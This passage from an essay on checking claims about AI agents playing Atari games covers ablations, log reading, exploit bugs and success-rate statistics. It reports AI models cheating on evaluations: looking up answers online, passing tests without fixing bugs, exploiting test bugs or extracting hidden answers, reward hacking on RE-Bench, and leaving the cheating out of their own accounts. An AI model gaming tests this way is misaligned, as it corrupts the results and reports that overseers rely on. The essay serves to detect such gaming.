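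The 10-in-15 figure probably overstates how fragile the agents were, because the researchers chose changes on which most agents did badly. An agent can also still score well after a large drop. Over a wider set of variations, IMPALA's average still exceeded the expert human reference. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) add that nobody has put the changes on a common scale of difficulty, so a 50% drop may mean different things in different games. Comparisons with people help, but they need enough players. People's scores rose in the altered Ms. Pac-Man maze in the 2024 study, which averaged as few as three players per game, but fell after a similar change in the larger study.

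*JAXtari* makes such experiments much faster. PPO can train on 100 million steps in less than an hour on one graphics chip. In a set of 15 games that includes Montezuma's Revenge, most changes to the games again lowered PPO's scores. But trained agents don't carry over reliably from one simulator to another, so an outsider can't rely on testing someone else's ALE agent in JAXtari. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score is ambiguous.

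*HackAtari* offers a way to test the claim people usually want to make about Montezuma's Revenge, that an agent has learned to play the game. It can put the player in a randomly chosen part of the game after each death or restart. An agent that has learned to handle ropes, ladders and skulls should still make some progress, while one that has learned a single route probably won't. If the agent is a language model, the tester could also change the map so that no published walkthrough describes it.

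### Switching off one permission at a time

Suppose a model finished a game while it could load saved positions, read memory, keep notes and run code. An outsider can measure what each permission contributed with an ablation, which means switching that permission off and having the model play again. Testing all four takes five sets of runs, one with every permission on and four with a different permission off in each.

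Switching off one permission at a time can give misleading results when one permission can replace another. If a model can store the map in either its notes or a file it writes with code, switching off either one may change nothing. Only a run without both would show that the model needs some kind of memory. Testing every combination of four permissions takes 2⁴ = 16 sets of runs. OpenAI changed two memory settings together when it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and two more sets of runs would have shown how much each setting contributed.

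Repeating a task like Astra's run through Portal ten times in each of five conditions would cost about $28,600 at list price and take nearly 50 days if the runs were done one after another. With only one run per condition, the tester could easily mistake luck for the effect of a permission.

Developers often ablate the parts of their method but not its permissions, such as resets. Mhammedi and Cohan, for example, ran eight GowU searches without the step that periodically moves every copy in a group to the winner's position. These searches did only slightly better than the version without a measure of familiarity, which never finished the first level. The step therefore matters, but the test doesn't measure the value of resets, since GowU can't run without them.

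An ablation measures how much an agent depends on part of the harness under one setup. A network that has always received the console's memory will fail if the harness stops providing it, even though the same kind of network might learn to play from the screen. Retraining a network from the screen alone would test that possibility, but it takes much more compute.

An outsider can use the same method to check a claim that a model failed, adding permissions instead of removing them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that supplying a missing tool often improves performance by more than 10%.

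### Reading the logs

Evaluators who read the records of their tests have found passes that should not count. Most of the published cases come from programming and computer security, where a system can get the required result in a way the testers meant to rule out. A game-playing agent would be doing the same thing if it claimed to have explored a pyramid but had loaded a guide instead.

In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used an AI tool to search its old evaluation logs for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5 found answers or walkthroughs online three times, and OpenAI's older o3 did so once. On 498 programming tasks, o4-mini passed five by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the bug. CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests and that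 failed attempts were much more common, though its tool may have missed some cases.

A few invalid passes can still decide a result. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person needs) that a model completes half the time. In some runs the model had exploited bugs in the test or extracted hidden answers. The estimate depended on how METR counted those runs:

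| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

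Reading the log is a more reliable check than asking the model what it did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model examined tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases, and people also review transcripts before AISI publishes a capability result.

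An outsider can also use logs to find that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. They recommend recording everything the agent received, every step it took and the grader's decision. For a game, this means recording the prompt, the tools, and every save, load, memory read and human message, with the frame at which each occurred.

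A program can count saves and loads exactly, but someone has to judge whether a message was a hint. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for refusals using words such as "sorry", which didn't work because models refused in too many different ways. The guide suggests reading the logs of runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and of runs in which an agent solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, a run that collected the second key without any record of collecting the first would deserve a close look.

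CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. If one run in 100 contains a violation, a reader who picks 20 logs at random has an 18% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18). The reader would need to check 299 logs for a 95% chance.

Even a complete log can't record a conversation in the room or a failed run that the tester deleted. Replaying the logged actions can reveal some kinds of editing, since they must still produce the published score, but it can't reveal that a run is missing.

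### Do points from a bug count?

Sometimes the replay, logs and score counter all match, and people still dispute the score. Mhammedi and Cohan found an undocumented bug in the middle room of each level of Montezuma's Revenge. If the player jumps left off the rope and touches the rolling skull's platform while carrying a key, the key disappears and the player gets points as if for opening a door. Because the first room's key reappears, an agent can repeat the trick forever without leaving the level.

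Their search harness checks for this whenever the player earns points. It compares a 20-by-20-pixel piece of the screen with stored pictures of the room, then looks in the last four frames for the sudden movement of a jump from the rope. If both match, the harness treats that copy of the game as dead, and the search continues from another copy.

They did not block the reappearing key itself, which they call "a feature of the game, not a bug". Some levels need the first room's key more than once, so a player may have to wait for it to reappear. The developers of the single-demonstration agent hadn't known that it does, but this is no reason to reject their agent's points, because the game's designers put the key there for players to use.

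The best-known disputed score comes from Q\*bert. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolutionary method to train networks to play the game. One network finished the first level and then hopped in a way that looked random. The platforms began to blink, the game never moved on to the next round, and the score climbed to nearly a million. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) puts the previous record for such agents at around 24,000 and reports that even the developers of another version of Q\*bert had not known about the bug.

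Another network lured an enemy into following it off the edge. The network lost a life but gained enough points for a new one, so it could repeat the trick. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this an interesting strategy and use the word "bug" only for the blinking platforms. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* says the networks exploited two bugs in Q\*bert, presumably including this one, so even specialists disagree about when clever play becomes exploiting a bug.

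One argument for counting such points is that the agent's task was to raise the score, and nobody told it which points wouldn't count. Finding a trick that people had missed for decades is also an achievement in exploration. And if evaluators remove points whenever they dislike how an agent earned them, they can adjust any result to suit themselves.

The argument against counting points earned through an exploit is that readers treat the score as a measure of progress through the game. They take 100,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge to mean that an agent got far into the pyramid, but an agent that scores from the same key for hours has not. Human reference scores usually come from players who didn't know the trick, so they aren't a fair comparison either.

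It makes sense to count points gained through a bug in the game when the claim is about the score, and to exclude them when the claim is about exploring or finishing the game. A tester can publish both numbers, as METR did with its time horizons, and should state the rule before the runs begin. Bugs in the emulator or harness are not part of the game. When the ALE misread Go-Explore's score as a loss of a million points, the error was in the test software, and correcting it did not change the game. If a bug's source is unclear, someone can try to reproduce it by hand on an original console.

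### How many successes are enough?

A single success proves that success is possible, but it says little about how often to expect it. If all n attempts succeed, the lowest success rate p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the solution of

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Result | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
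| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

The bound applies to bad behaviour too. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an outsider's test of o3 on one of METR's programming tasks. The outsider ran the task ten times, and an AI judge decided that o3 had gamed the scoring in all ten runs. If the judge was right, the bound implies that o3 would game the scoring at least 74% of the time on that task with that setup.

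The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten replays of Weng's 400-point route with the same seed would all succeed, but they would provide no more evidence than one. The tester has to vary the seed or turn on sticky actions to make the attempts independent.

It also assumes that the tester reports every attempt. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 tries with probability

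1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Someone who runs a poor agent repeatedly for an afternoon will probably get a good video of it. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt supports a lower bound of 5% on the agent's success rate, whereas one success in 20 attempts supports only 0.26%. If nobody knows how many attempts there were, the video supports no useful bound. Announcing the number of runs in advance removes this problem and requires no extra runs.

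The Q\*bert network shows how misleading a selected run can be. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested it in 30 games that differed only in their opening moments, and it scored low in 22. The eight good games put the success rate at about 27%, with a lower bound of 14%. At a 27% rate, anyone who recorded ten games would have a better than 95% chance of capturing at least one very high score.

The network averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, so the average describes neither its good games nor its bad ones. That average also came from the best of three training runs. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, so someone who repeated the training once might never see the bug.

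### When outsiders can't run the model

Replay works even if the model is secret, because it needs only the actions. The other checks depend on access to the model. Outsiders can rent many closed models through an API, but the company decides which settings they may change and how much of the reasoning they see. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both out of part of its study.

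If a company withdraws a model version, nobody outside the company can run it again, and a newer version with a similar name may play quite differently. The tester therefore has to save the action log, harness log and exact settings when running the test.

Training can take so much computing that even the original researchers can't check their own work. Training the single-demonstration agent took 128 graphics chips two weeks, so its developers did it only once. Testing a finished network takes far less computing than training one. If developers publish the trained network, outsiders can test how well it plays altered games, but not how reliably the training method produces such networks.

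A third party can examine a closed model without making the model public. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got access to the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

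For a game, a simpler and stricter arrangement could have the third party run the harness on its own computers while the developer keeps the model. The third party would choose seeds the developer had never seen, keep the full logs and publish the number of attempts. CAISI recommends clear rules in the prompt and standard expectations about what an agent may do, so the two sides should agree on these before the first run. The third party also needs the right to publish a failure without the developer's approval.

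Ten games would cost about $5,700 in model use at the list price of Astra's Portal run. That is a lot for a hobbyist but a small expense for a company that wants to convince people its model can finish the game.
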